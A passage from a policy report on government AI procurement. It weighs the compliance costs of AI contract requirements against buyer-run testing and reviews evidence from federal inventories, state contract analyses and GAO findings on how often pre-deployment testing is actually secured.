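Heavy requirements can do harm by delaying a useful product. If a breast-screening service like the one in the Swedish trial spent an extra year on paperwork, it would miss the chance to find some cancers early.

Requirements can also favour large vendors, because much of the cost of meeting them is the same for any size of contract. The Federation of American Scientists puts the median state AI contract at about $1 million. If a vendor has to spend $50,000 on documents and lawyers, that is 5% of a $1 million contract but half of a $100,000 one. PSC (2026), a trade association for government contractors, asked GSA to phase in its clause and reduce the compliance burden. Large companies, including Palantir, Microsoft and Nvidia, also objected (Will, 2026, *Revised GSA AI clause hasn't fully calmed industry concerns, comments show*). They complained,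 among other things, that the draft might exclude open-source AI, and GSA later relaxed some requirements for open models.

This argument applies more to paperwork than to testing. Under the sample condition, the buyer prepares the test cases and the vendor mainly has to provide access. A small company with a good product may prefer such a test to a long questionnaire, because it can win by performing well. Buyers can also save the most demanding tests for products that could cause serious harm, although classifying products takes judgement. An official in charge of AI purchasing told Zick and colleagues that departments most often asked whether their system was risky enough to need extra checks.

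### Whether the rules changed what buyers test

There is little evidence on how rules affect testing, and none of it compares testing before and after a rule took effect. AI Analytics' *The Federal AI Use Case Inventory* lists 445 high-impact federal systems, of which 45 (about 10%) have pre-deployment testing marked as established. Some of the others may also have been tested, because some agencies left the answer blank and others said the work was in progress. OMB's *Guidance on 2025 Agency Artificial Intelligence Reporting* (2025) also required agencies to submit their lists by December 2025, more than three months before they had to comply with the testing rule. A list compiled after April 2026 would be a much better guide to compliance.

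AI-specific terms still seem to be uncommon in state contracts. The Federation of American Scientists analysed more than 1,000 AI contracts from California, Florida and Utah and classed 77% of the provisions as standard boilerplate. Only 2.4% dealt with fairness and accountability. These are percentages of provisions, not contracts, so they don't measure how many buyers secured a test. For example, a single strong acceptance condition in a contract with 200 provisions would make up 0.5% of them.

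Agencies have also been slow to learn from one another. According to k4i's *Federal Agencies Are Buying AI Fast—and Making Expensive Mistakes*, the Government Accountability Office examined 13 AI purchases at four federal agencies and found that none of the agencies required staff to collect lessons from AI purchases, such as which testing terms had worked. All four agreed to start, and two set target dates in the summer of 2026.
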